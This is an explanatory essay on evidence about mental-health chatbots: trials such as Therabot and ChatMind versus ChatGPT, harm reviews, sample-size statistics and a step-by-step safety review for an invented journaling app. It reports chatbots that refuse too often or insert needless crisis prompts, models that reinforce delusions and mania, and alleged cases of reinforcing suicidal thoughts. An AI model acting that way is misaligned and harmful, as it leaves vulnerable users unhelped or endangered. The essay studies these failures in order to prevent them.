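Dartmouth College researchers ran what the college calls the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) describe the trial in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They used online advertisements to recruit 210 US adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot, a text chatbot, and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could then use it unprompted for another four.

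The Therabot group improved more than the waiting-list group on all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages are changes from the start of the trial among Therabot's users, so they include any improvement that would have happened without it.

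A better guide is the effect size, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, put the trial's effect sizes between 0.63 and 0.90, which are large. Psychotherapy for depression typically achieves between 0.11 and 0.61, according to figures cited by Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. Therabot may be unusually effective, or the comparison with a waiting list may have made it look more effective than it is.

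A waiting list accounts for natural recovery, but Therabot's users also received daily prompts, something to do and a reason to expect improvement. They reported their symptoms knowing they had the chatbot. People on the waiting list may have put off seeking other help because they expected to get the chatbot soon. The trial therefore shows that using Therabot was better than waiting, but not whether the therapy in its replies caused the benefit or whether a diary or an ordinary chatbot would have worked as well. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control, meaning a comparison group that gets something else to use.

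The participants were also a selected group. They qualified by their scores on screening questionnaires, according to Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registration, although Dartmouth describes them as diagnosed. Some probably would not have been diagnosed in a clinical interview. The researchers excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. The trial therefore provides little evidence about users with mania or psychosis, with whom the chatbots in the SIM-VAIL audit went wrong fastest.

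Staff also reviewed Therabot's conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in total, so staff corrected about one reply for every 2,000 messages. That rate is low for a trial, but at the same rate a service that received a million messages a day would need about 500 corrections a day.

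A developer who copied the chatbot without the staff would be offering something the trial did not test. Heinz told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Kuta and colleagues included the active comparison that the Therabot trial lacked. They randomly assigned English-speaking adults to three groups for three weeks and analysed data from 147 of them. One group was to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people set goals and find small steps towards them. Another was to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. The third used no chatbot.

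The table shows how much more each chatbot group's scores changed than those of the group with no chatbot:

| Measure (range) | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, PHQ-9 (0–27) | −2.67 | −2.47 |
| Anxiety, GAD-7 (0–21) | −1.98 | −1.41 |
| Severity and impairment from depression, ODSIS (0–20) | −1.13 | −0.54 |
| Well-being, WHO-5 (0–25) | +0.64 | +1.02 |

Only the PHQ-9 results were statistically significant, and Kuta and colleagues treat the ChatGPT result as exploratory. Both fall short of the roughly 3.3 points commonly taken as the smallest change that matters to a patient.

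ChatMind did 0.19 points better than ChatGPT on the PHQ-9, with a 95% interval from 2.59 points better to 2.20 points worse. Although the trial was small, that interval excludes an average difference of 3.3 points in either direction. This assumes that the 55 of 147 participants who did not complete the final survey were like those who did. In the ChatMind group, 39% finished all their sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind was harder to set up.

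The volunteers in this trial improved on average after using GPT-4o, but the same model usually reinforced delusions and mania in Transluce's simulated conversations. The volunteers were not in psychiatric treatment, so their improvement doesn't show how the chatbot would affect someone with psychosis.

### Other results from 2026

In April, *JAMA Network Open* published *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, a randomised trial by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues of Kai, another conversational agent. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, Kai improved general distress and positive functioning but not symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers thought Kai was best suited to early intervention or use alongside other care. According to a news release on EurekAlert! (2026), Kai has a human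 support team that is available around the clock and receives an alert when the system detects acute distress.

The Wysa trial is the clearest null result, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't work. Researchers screened 2,161 patients and invited 625, of whom 99 consented and 76 entered the trial. They then lost touch with 30 of those 76. Individual scores varied widely, so a trial of this size could easily have missed a benefit of two points.

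Pooling several trials gives steadier estimates. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, published in November, combines ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds an effect size of 0.40 for depression. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants show practically no effect (0.03, interval −0.09 to 0.15). *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, an October analysis of trials with university students, finds effect sizes of 0.41 for depression and 0.44 for anxiety, but these come from only three and four comparisons, respectively, all with groups that received little or nothing.

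The students' analysis also includes two comparisons of a chatbot called MYLO with another conversational program. MYLO had no reliable advantage, but the interval for depression was so wide that MYLO could have been much better or much worse.

The evidence for a modest short-term effect on depression is fairly consistent, at least when chatbots are compared with little or no treatment, but the effect may not last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, which found smaller effects (0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety) and nothing substantial at three months. Many of the chatbots in such analyses are older than today's language models, which might do better. The Therabot trial can't show whether the benefit lasts three months, because its last measurement was at eight weeks.

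### Would a trial notice serious harm?

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100 over eight weeks. A trial the size of Therabot's, with 106 users of the chatbot, would have about a 34% chance (0.99^106) of seeing nobody harmed. If a trial that size found no cases of some harm, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%, at 95% confidence.

The comparison group makes this harder, because some people on a waiting list will also get worse. If *p* is the rate of a harm without the chatbot and *q* the rate with it, then a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about this many people in each group:

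*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%. None of the chatbot trials above is close to that size. The Therabot trial also excluded some of the people most likely to come to harm.

Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents or adverse events. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of their questionnaires had questions specifically about harm, and someone whose condition worsened might well have been among the 55 people who did not complete the final survey.

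Questionnaire scores can also improve without any change in the outcome that matters most. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* tested an app, not a chatbot, that delivered an established suicide-prevention treatment to hospital patients. The researchers followed them for up to two years. The app led to a lasting reduction in suicidal thoughts but had no effect on the time to a first suicide attempt, and the researchers stopped the trial early because they were unlikely to find one. The sample was too small to measure any effect on deaths. A reduction in reported suicidal thoughts is good, but developers shouldn't assume that it means fewer suicide attempts.

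### Where does the 16% figure come from?

BN and colleagues write in their abstract that only 16% of chatbot interventions based on language models "have undergone rigorous clinical efficacy testing", a figure they take from a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues. Later in the paper, they instead describe it as the share of *studies* of such chatbots that tested clinical efficacy. The share for rule-based chatbots, which follow a script, was 50%.

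The two descriptions are not equivalent, because a count of studies includes a chatbot with five studies five times and leaves out an app that nobody has studied. The figure doesn't measure the share of chatbots on the market that have had a trial. I would guess that share is lower than 16%, because an app can go on sale without any published research. The figure also includes trials whatever their result, so it doesn't mean that 16% of chatbots work. It predates the trials of 2026. The fall from 50% may be partly because rule-based chatbots have had longer to reach the trial stage.

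The study by Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues, for example, did not test efficacy. Four members of the research team played three invented patients and rated 816 exchanges with two models on eight qualities, including safety. They sensibly involved no patients at this stage, because an untested chatbot might have hurt them. They judged safety by whether the replies stigmatised or blamed the user, recommended particular drugs, or encouraged self-harm or stopping treatment, so the ratings don't show whether using the chatbot would harm patients.

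BN and colleagues also cite a review by Gaus and colleagues, which found that only 16% of client-facing studies screened the model's output for harmful content and only 18% had a procedure for detecting acute risk, such as self-harm. This 16% measures something different from the earlier 16%.

### How much do researchers know about harm?

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 articles and listed 22 types of risk and harm. The list comes from only 32 of the articles, and these discuss what could go wrong but don't measure it. Some of the concerns listed are much more serious than others. They include false information, which 12 articles mention, and the possibility that people will feel overwhelmed by the number of chatbots on offer, which one article mentions.

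Another 29 articles are empirical studies of chatbots as mental-health support. Eighteen of these tested chatbots on written cases or benchmarks, and only two examined patients' interactions with a chatbot. Diel and colleagues say they can't tell how often the harms occur or how badly they affect people. A user may follow bad advice or ignore it. They call the question of whether inappropriate replies damage users' mental health "unresearched". The one survey in this group suggested that harmful content seldom affected regular users.

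The best causal evidence in the review comes from several experiments in which people who had handed a mental task to a chatbot did worse on later tasks. This is a different kind of harm from psychosis, on which the review found seven articles, six of them conceptual.

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out articles on benefits, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They included preprints and did not grade the quality of the studies. Agreement between the people who chose the articles was only moderate (0.44 out of 1).

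### What do usage figures and lawsuits show?

Records of real use cover far more people than any trial. In *Chatbot Safety*, a February 2026 column, Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes that an estimated 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal intent each week. In an August 2026 review, Diel and colleagues trace a matching figure, about 0.15% of users, to OpenAI's 2025 estimate, but describe it more broadly, as signs of severe distress that include suicidal thoughts and delusions. The review gives no newer figure.

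OpenAI made the estimate with automatic classifiers, and nobody outside the company has verified it. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 non-suicidal users, they would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, two-thirds of the reported total. They would also miss people who only hint at their intentions. The true number could be well below or well above 1.2 million, but it is very probably large enough that any developer with millions of users should expect suicidal people to use its product every day.

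The figure counts people who were in danger while using ChatGPT. It does not show that ChatGPT put them in danger, since some people turn to a chatbot for help because they are in distress. Insel points out that about half of those who die by suicide in the United States are in treatment for a mental disorder, and nobody concludes from this that treatment causes suicide.

Two studies in the review by Diel and colleagues show that a simple association can mislead. Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychological and social outcomes, yet the conditions the researchers assigned made no significant difference. Someone with only the usage records might have concluded that the chatbot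 was making people lonely or dependent. Diel and colleagues include this trial but say elsewhere that they found no randomised trials.

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that chatbots reinforced the suicidal thoughts of users who then died. In one case that BN and colleagues mention, a 14-year-old had been using a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. According to Diel and colleagues, no court has decided whether these claims are true.

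An authentic transcript can prove that a product gave a dangerous reply to a real, vulnerable person. This is stronger evidence than the same reply to a simulated user, and a single case is enough to justify fixing the fault. But a transcript can't show whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. Lawsuits can't show how common such deaths are, because they involve only deaths that a family connected with a chatbot and took to court. People a chatbot helped, for example by persuading them to ring a friend, are unlikely to appear in any record.

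Developers can learn more by reviewing their own conversations. Insel describes how Slingshot examined 20,000 conversations with its chatbot, Ash:

1. A model judge flagged 800 of them as high risk for suicide or self-harm.
2. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of the 800.
3. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found 80 that were truly high risk.
4. Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of those 80.

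Insel reports this as three failures in 800, or 0.38%. Using 800 as the denominator makes the result look better than it should, because clinicians had decided that 264 of those conversations were not high risk. If all 456 that the classifier caught were genuine, there were 536 high-risk conversations, and the classifier missed 80 of them, or 15%. Ash's replies made up for nearly all of these misses, which is encouraging. But clinicians did not look for dangerous conversations among the 19,200 that the judge had not flagged, and the review did not include any follow-up on what happened to users.

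### Do benchmark scores predict what happens to users?

None of the trials described here tested whether models with higher benchmark scores help people more or harm them less. The comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT comes closest, but it compared two products, not benchmark scores. Diel and colleagues found the same lack of evidence, reporting that nobody has researched how bad replies affect users' health.

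Even steps that seem obviously right need testing. DistressBench and VERA-MH give a model credit for directing a user in crisis to human help, such as a crisis line, but that credit is not evidence that users seek the help. Insel writes that there is little evidence that displaying a crisis line's number is effective. In the only study of uptake he knows of, about a third of users said they would follow the suggestion, and nobody checked how many did. Giving the number is still sensible because it takes almost no effort and may help.

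A step that protects one patient may interfere with another's treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for PTSD, patients recall a traumatic event in detail, and a therapist who calms them too soon can stop the treatment from working. BN and colleagues gave four models 250 scenarios from this therapy. All four scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging what the patient had said, but in the most severe scenarios, three scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. They tended to calm the patient, offer false reassurance or insert crisis resources into the exercise.

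Three model judges gave those marks, so the marks are not evidence that any patient would have done worse. A cautious clinician might also prefer a chatbot that stops the exercise when nobody is there to supervise it. A rubric only reflects which approach its makers prefer, while a trial could compare how patients do under each.

A simple randomized trial could test whether scores predict outcomes. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of two versions of a product that differed only in the underlying model, one with a high score and one with a lower score. The difference in benefit would probably be small, because even ChatMind and ChatGPT had similar results. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.1, the trial would need about 1,570 people in each group. The two groups together would be more than twice the size of all ten depression studies in the November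 analysis combined. A university would struggle to recruit that many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could do so quickly, provided that participants consented and staff were ready to step in.

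## What should a safety review before deployment contain?

Suppose a university wants to offer its students Daybook, an invented journaling assistant. A student writes about their day, and Daybook reflects back what they wrote and asks a question. It runs on a commercial language model and works only in text. The university expects about 4,000 students to use it in the first year.

An emotional benchmark can help a developer choose a model before the review begins. Daybook's developer could compare candidates on AttuneBench, mainly on emotion tracking, and perhaps rule out one or two. A safety review then examines whether the whole product is safe enough for its intended use, and the reviewers need the power to refuse deployment.

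| Step | Who does it | What it produces | What stops the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | Product lead and a clinician | A statement of what the product is for, who may use it and who may not | No plan for excluded people who use it anyway |
| 2. Hazards | A clinician trained in risk management, engineers, former patients | A log of each hazard's severity, likelihood and safeguard | A severe hazard without a safeguard |
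| 3. Tests of the exact product | Testers outside the product team | Results, with the version of every component | A launch version that differs from the tested one |
| 4. Clinical tests | Clinicians who speak the users' languages | Marked transcripts, by type of risk, user group and language | A group or language that nobody tested |
| 5. Pass marks | Clinicians and a statistician | A signed, dated list | Any missed mark |
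| 6. Trial run of the route to human help | The staff who will answer alerts | Response times for test alerts | An alert that reaches nobody |
| 7. Supervised pilot | Clinicians and a small group of volunteers | A log of harms and near misses | A serious harm that nobody outside the team has investigated |
| 8. Decision | A panel independent of the product team | A written decision with reasons | The panel's refusal |
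| 9. Monitoring | A named clinician who can switch the product off | Regular figures, incident reports, a fresh review after changes | Nobody with the time or authority to do it |

Steps 3 to 5 overlap. The clinicians write their tests and fix the pass marks before anyone sees a result.

### What Daybook is for, and what could go wrong

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US group of health systems, companies and patient organisations. In its July guidance on AI wellness apps, CHAI (2026) advises developers to set a product's boundaries according to how people use it rather than how it is marketed.

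Daybook's statement might say that it is for students aged 18 or over who want to write about everyday stress, and that it is not for emergencies, treatment, or anyone with psychosis or mania. The university can enforce the age limit using its own records. Most developers can't do this as easily, and CHAI's *Wellness Applications* notes that products have no standard way to keep minors out.

The university can't enforce the rest. Some students will use Daybook late at night while in crisis, and a student in a manic episode is unlikely to think the exclusion applies to them. A written exclusion does little to protect these students, so the clinician should assume they will use Daybook and record the risks to them in the hazard log.

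To rate severity, the developer could borrow the NHS scale for health software in England. One death counts as "major" and several as "catastrophic". Severe psychological trauma is "considerable" for one patient and "major" for several. Part of the log might look like this:

| Hazard | Severity | How often the situation may arise | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student expresses suicidal thoughts and Daybook only sympathises | Major | 120 times a year | A direct question and a route to a counsellor |
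| A student gets worse over weeks, with no single alarming entry | Major | 40 students a year | A weekly check across entries |
| A student becomes delusional and Daybook admires their ideas | Considerable | 4 students a year | Instructions not to endorse such beliefs; a counsellor's review |
| A harmless entry leads to an unwanted phone call | Below considerable | Unknown | A question before any call |

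The frequencies are guesses, and data from the pilot should replace them. The number of people affected matters because a fault in Daybook's instructions would recur for every student who wrote something similar that week, whereas a tired counsellor may mishandle one conversation.

### Testing the product that students will use

*Mindbench.ai* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website for comparing chatbots used in mental health. The site profiles each chatbot with 107 technical questions, separating those about the underlying model, such as its security certificates, from those about the particular tool, such as how long it stores conversations. Daybook's testers should also distinguish the model from the tool, and type into the app itself, with the instructions, memory and filters that students will have.

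For example, a tester playing a student mentions a past suicide attempt in week one, then writes in week four that she is "tired of all of it". A good model with both entries would probably ask about suicide. But Daybook keeps only a short summary of older entries, and a test of the model alone would not reveal that the summary left out the attempt.

Memory can also do harm. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) recommends limiting it so that users don't feel they have a continuing relationship with a chatbot. However, CHAI reports that dependence and some signs of crisis often emerged only over many chats. Daybook could keep a brief record of risk for its safety checks and forget the rest. The university would have to tell students about this record, and some might then write less frankly.

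The instructions need testing for the same reason. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) told nine older models to answer as a licensed psychiatrist. Their results may not apply to Daybook, whose instructions should forbid it from making any such claim about itself.

In step 4, clinicians write entries with three kinds of risk:

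- **Explicit:** a student writes that she has been thinking about suicide.
- **Indirect:** a student writes that his flatmates won't have to put up with him much longer.
- **Slowly emerging:** over 20 entries, a student sleeps less and less, leaves the choir and begins a plan to replace the physics department.

They also write harmless entries with alarming words in them, such as a poem about death.

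Clinicians have to define what counts as a good reply, because a reply that sounds reassuring isn't always good. Dwyer and colleagues give an example from the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, a test of how well people respond to someone in crisis. A client says their thoughts are too terrible to tell anybody. One helper answers that the client can tell them because they are a trained professional. Another says the client seems to expect people to be shocked. Experts rated the first reply −2.14 and the second +2.14, on a scale from −3 to +3.

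Testers can compare user groups by sending the same entry twice and changing only the student's name or background. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* cites a study that did this with psychiatric cases and four models. Raters scored how much race changed each answer, from 0 (hardly at all) to 3 (a racist response). The framework reports an average score of 1.37 when only a name implied the patient's race, and 1.93 when the case stated it.

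Many of Daybook's students write in Mandarin. Mandarin-speaking clinicians should write new entries for them instead of translating the English ones, because a hint that is obvious in one language may not exist in another.

A model judge can mark most of the transcripts, as long as clinicians read all the apparent failures and a sample of the passes. In CounselBench, another test that CHAI describes, model judges overrated replies and rarely flagged the toxic or incorrect ones.

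### How many clean conversations are enough?

If Daybook handles 200 test conversations about suicide without a failure, its true failure rate could still be well above zero. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high that rate could be.

1. Call the true failure rate *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. Find the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely, so this value is the 95% upper bound.
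3. Take natural logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes 200 test conversations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%. A single failure in 200 raises the bound to about 2.4%. To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

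Whether 1.5% is acceptable depends on how many people the product reaches. With 120 conversations about suicide a year, Daybook would mishandle at most about two. An estimated 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal intent, and even if each had only one such conversation, the same rate would mean up to 18,000 failures a week. A general chatbot therefore needs a much stricter pass mark than a product used at one university.

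The rule assumes that each test is a fresh draw from the situations that matter. Repeated simulated users break this assumption. If 20 simulated students have ten conversations each, the ten conversations of one student are likely to go well or badly together, because they have the same backstory and the same way of hinting. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

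effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of conversations per simulated user, and *r* is how strongly results from the same user's conversations correlate, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the 200 conversations are equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.5% to about 8%. If *r* is 1, they are equivalent to only 20, and the bound is about 14%.

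The developer can't estimate *r* if the model never fails, because there are no failures to correlate. The cautious choice is to count simulated users instead of conversations. Transluce's evaluation gave each model about four conversations with each of 157 simulated users, or 628 in all. For a model with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.5% if we count conversations, but 1.9% if we count users.

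Even 200 different simulated students are not fully independent if one language model plays them all. The model may make them all articulate and willing to answer questions, and more conversations with it won't correct that. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of student the model never plays.

Near-identical wordings of one message are still worth testing. CHAI recommends grouping them into clusters and checking that the product treats the wordings in each cluster alike. In the rule of three, each cluster should count as roughly one test.

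Published frameworks seldom supply pass marks. For many of its measures, CHAI reports no accepted threshold and leaves developers to fix their own in advance. Daybook's might be:

- no failures in 300 distinct scenarios with explicit risk, where a failure is a reply that doesn't ask about danger or offer a route to a person;
- a suitable follow-up question in at least 95% of the scenarios with indirect risk, and at least 90% in each language and user group;
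- a comment on the change, or an alert, in at least 90% of the scenarios with slowly emerging risk;
- a refusal or an alert to staff in no more than 5% of the harmless entries.

None of these is an average, because an average can hide a few very bad replies. Badawi and colleagues had two evaluators with psychiatric training rate 4,500 single replies, and the average safety score was 4.89. They sensibly also counted the low scores and noted each model's worst. The models scored lower on empathy (4.03) than on safety, the reverse of the pattern in DistressBench, possibly because the study used general counselling questions instead of crises.

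None of Daybook's marks is an emotional-benchmark score either. Nobody knows what AttuneBench score would indicate that a model is safe for students, so any cutoff would be arbitrary.

The team must set the pass marks before testing, because people who have just seen three failures in 300 scenarios will be tempted to decide that 1% is acceptable. It must also report every run, because a product that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 scenarios in one run, but about a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five. After a failed run, the team should fix the fault and test again with new scenarios.

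### Reaching a person

Before launch, the university has to find out how many alerts its counsellors would receive. CHAI describes a crisis filter from the health-technology company Verily that caught 99.0% of crisis messages and correctly passed 99.2% of the others in the company's internal tests. In an external test, the figures were 98.2% and 85.9%.

Suppose Daybook's students send 10,000 messages a week in term time, and four come from someone in crisis. At the external rates, the filter would catch nearly all of those four but raise about 1,400 false alarms, compared with about 80 at the internal rates. Two duty counsellors could perhaps look at 80 messages, but they would soon stop reading 1,400 carefully.

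Daybook could respond to a flag by asking the student directly about suicide, and alert staff only if the answer or earlier entries suggest danger. It should not automatically clear the flag if the student says no, since many people who die by suicide have recently denied suicidal thoughts. A counsellor might also review denials from students who have mentioned a past attempt.

The American Psychological Association wants developers to test these escalation routes rigorously. For Daybook, staff could pose as students and send 20 test alerts at awkward times. Suppose 17 lead to a call from a counsellor within 15 minutes. Two go to a mailbox that nobody checks during the winter break, and one concerns a student on exchange in another country, where the emergency number on the screen doesn't work. Testing the language model would not have found either fault. The launch stops until the university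 has hired an out-of-hours service and corrected the numbers.

Next, two hundred students volunteer to pilot Daybook for ten weeks, knowing that counsellors will read some of what they write. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy*, urge developers to systematically collect data on adverse events, including times when a model behaves unexpectedly or misses a high-risk situation. A near miss therefore goes into the log even if the student came to no harm.

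Counsellors should read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the others. If they read 300 unflagged conversations and find no missed danger, the rule of three suggests that the filter misses danger in at most about 1% of them. (The true bound is somewhat higher, because several of the 300 may come from one student.)

If a volunteer attempts suicide or goes into hospital, the pilot pauses while someone outside the team reads the conversations. This gives the investigator a chance to find any fault in Daybook before it affects anyone else. Pausing doesn't mean Daybook was to blame, since some students in any group of 200 may become seriously ill during a term.

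With no serious harm among 200 students, the true rate could still be 1.5%. Without a comparison group, the pilot also can't show that Daybook helps. The pilot is useful for finding common problems, such as frequent false alarms or students who write for three hours a night.

### Who decides, and for how long?

The people who built Daybook have spent a year on it, and some may lose their jobs if it fails, so they should present the evidence but not make the decision. The panel that decides might consist of two outside clinicians, a safety engineer, a data protection specialist and a student who has had a mental illness. None of them should answer to the product team or gain from the launch.

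Daybook's developer could present the evidence as a clinical safety case, which *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe in a particular clinical setting. Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. They differ from compliance checks, in which people assume that a product is safe because it meets technical standards. The developer would have to argue that every hazard in the log has a working safeguard, and the panel would look for gaps in the argument.

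If Daybook asked a suitable follow-up question in 96% of the English scenarios with indirect risk but only 84% of the Mandarin ones, the panel could approve it in English and refuse it in Mandarin. The panel would also need to know what Daybook does when a student switches language halfway through an entry, because a label on the home page won't stop students from switching.

England's health service divides the responsibility between two organisations. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that, under DCB0129, the company keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case report. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, signs off the product. A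 company's own safety officer isn't fully independent, but the hospital or clinic also has to manage the risks. Daybook's university could likewise make its own assessment instead of relying on the developer's.

Every month after launch, the named clinician reviews the alerts, response times, complaints and a fresh sample of conversations. The American Psychological Association calls ongoing human audits of a representative sample the only scalable way to monitor systemic risks.

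The supplier will eventually retire the model. The developer can then use an emotional benchmark again, running AttuneBench on the replacement to check whether it is much worse than the old model at tracking emotion. If it is, there is no point in testing it further. Otherwise, the team repeats steps 3 to 6 with new scenarios and runs a shorter pilot. The 300 clean conversations with the old model don't count towards the new one's total.

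New instructions, a different filter, another language or a younger group of users should also trigger tests, but a cosmetic change, such as a new colour for the "save" button, should not. Before launch, the developer needs to write a list of the changes that require testing. The developer also needs to keep the old version ready so that staff can go back to it if something goes wrong.

### How do the published proposals compare?

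Dwyer and colleagues count at least 60 published frameworks for evaluating or regulating AI and argue that none gives people information they can act on today. The proposals most relevant here differ mainly in who should judge a product and by what standard.

Stade and colleagues propose READI (Readiness for AI Deployment and Implementation), which has six criteria: safety, privacy, equity, engagement, effectiveness and implementation. Their example is a chatbot for depression that detects suicidal messages and protects users' data. It does well on safety and privacy but falls short on effectiveness, because there is no evidence that it is better than no treatment. It may also fall short on engagement because its users spend so much time on it, although a developer who counted daily use as a success would see that as a strength.

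In *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Frances and Ruffalo propose comparing chatbots with human therapists. Both would respond to the same surrogate users, and judges, ideally experienced psychotherapists, would rate the replies without knowing who wrote them. To pass, a chatbot would have to match or beat the therapists, especially at withholding validation when appropriate.

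A human baseline would be valuable, because a score of 84% is hard to interpret without knowing what a therapist would score. But judges could often guess which replies came from a chatbot by their length and speed, unless researchers matched these. Psychiatrists also disagree a good deal about which replies are safe. A chatbot could match the average therapist and still fail badly in one conversation in 200. Frances and Ruffalo predict that current chatbots would fail decisively, but they haven't run the test.

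| Proposal | Most useful for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| READI (Stade and colleagues) | Checking that a review covers benefit, equity and overuse as well as safety | Pass marks |
| Health advisory (American Psychological Association) | Independent audits before release; human audits afterwards | How many tests, and what counts as passing |
| MindBench.ai (Dwyer and colleagues) | Comparing products on public, regularly updated information | Whether the scores predict harm |
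| Clinical-safety standards (NHS England) | Making named people responsible for each hazard | Hazards specific to AI |
| Blinded comparison (Psychiatric Times) | Showing how a chatbot compares with clinicians | Rare failures; products that aren't therapy |

The NHS standards are the only ones in the table with a long record of routine use, but the current versions date from 2018. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with software makers, care organisations and safety specialists. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They also said the standards neglected AI, monitoring after launch needed strengthening, and compliance checks were insufficient.

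A developer could reasonably use READI as the checklist, use the NHS documents as the paperwork and base step 8 on the advisory's independent audit. The pass marks would still have to be set in the review itself.

### Does review keep help from people who need it?

Many people who turn to chatbots can't get a therapist. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that some young people may have no other private or psychologically safe outlet. If Daybook helps, a four-month review delays that help for thousands of students, and those who stay lonely in the meantime will get no public attention.

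This is a real drawback, but probably a modest one for a product like Daybook. Trials of chatbots built for therapy have mostly found small to moderate short-term benefits, and nobody has shown even that much for a journaling assistant. The pilot takes up ten of the weeks, and 200 students already have the product during it. Much of the other work can happen in parallel.

Scarcity of care also makes failures more dangerous, because a student with no other help has no counsellor who might notice what Daybook has missed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* warns that new tools could worsen the scarcity by displacing in-person services in rural and poorly served areas. It also says that nobody has systematically evaluated any large deployment for its effects on equity.

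Clinicians report both benefits and harms from patients' use of chatbots. In an April 2026 survey of US psychologists described by Epocrates, 68% of those whose patients had used chatbots said that the patients felt supported or validated, 36% reported patients becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. These are shares of psychologists, not of patients, and only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey. Far more psychologists were worried about harm than reported seeing it. According to EurekAlert!, 97% of the psychologists surveyed said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs.

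The objection is most persuasive when a panel compares a product with an ideal therapist its users will never have. Many students without Daybook will use a general chatbot or nothing, so the testers should run the step 4 scenarios on the chatbots students already use. If Daybook does clearly better, and its route to a counsellor works, delaying it for months to improve it further could leave students worse off.

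### Will reviewers make chatbots refuse too much?

Reviewers have a reason to prefer a product that refuses too often, even though such a product isn't safe either. A panel gets the blame if a student dies after using Daybook, but not if a grieving student gives up because Daybook answers every mention of death with a phone number.

The review should count needless refusals as failures and set a limit on them, such as the 5% limit for Daybook. The harmless entries should be difficult to classify. CHAI describes CRADLE Bench, a test that distinguishes current crises from past ones, so developers can check whether a filter raises an alarm over something that ended years ago. A student who writes about surviving a suicide attempt at 15 may need a thoughtful question, but probably not a call from the duty counsellor.

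The two pass marks will sometimes conflict, because a more sensitive filter catches more crises but also interrupts more poems. Technical evidence alone can't settle how many interruptions are acceptable for each crisis caught, which is a good reason to include former patients on the panel as well as clinicians.

### What about the chatbots that people already use?

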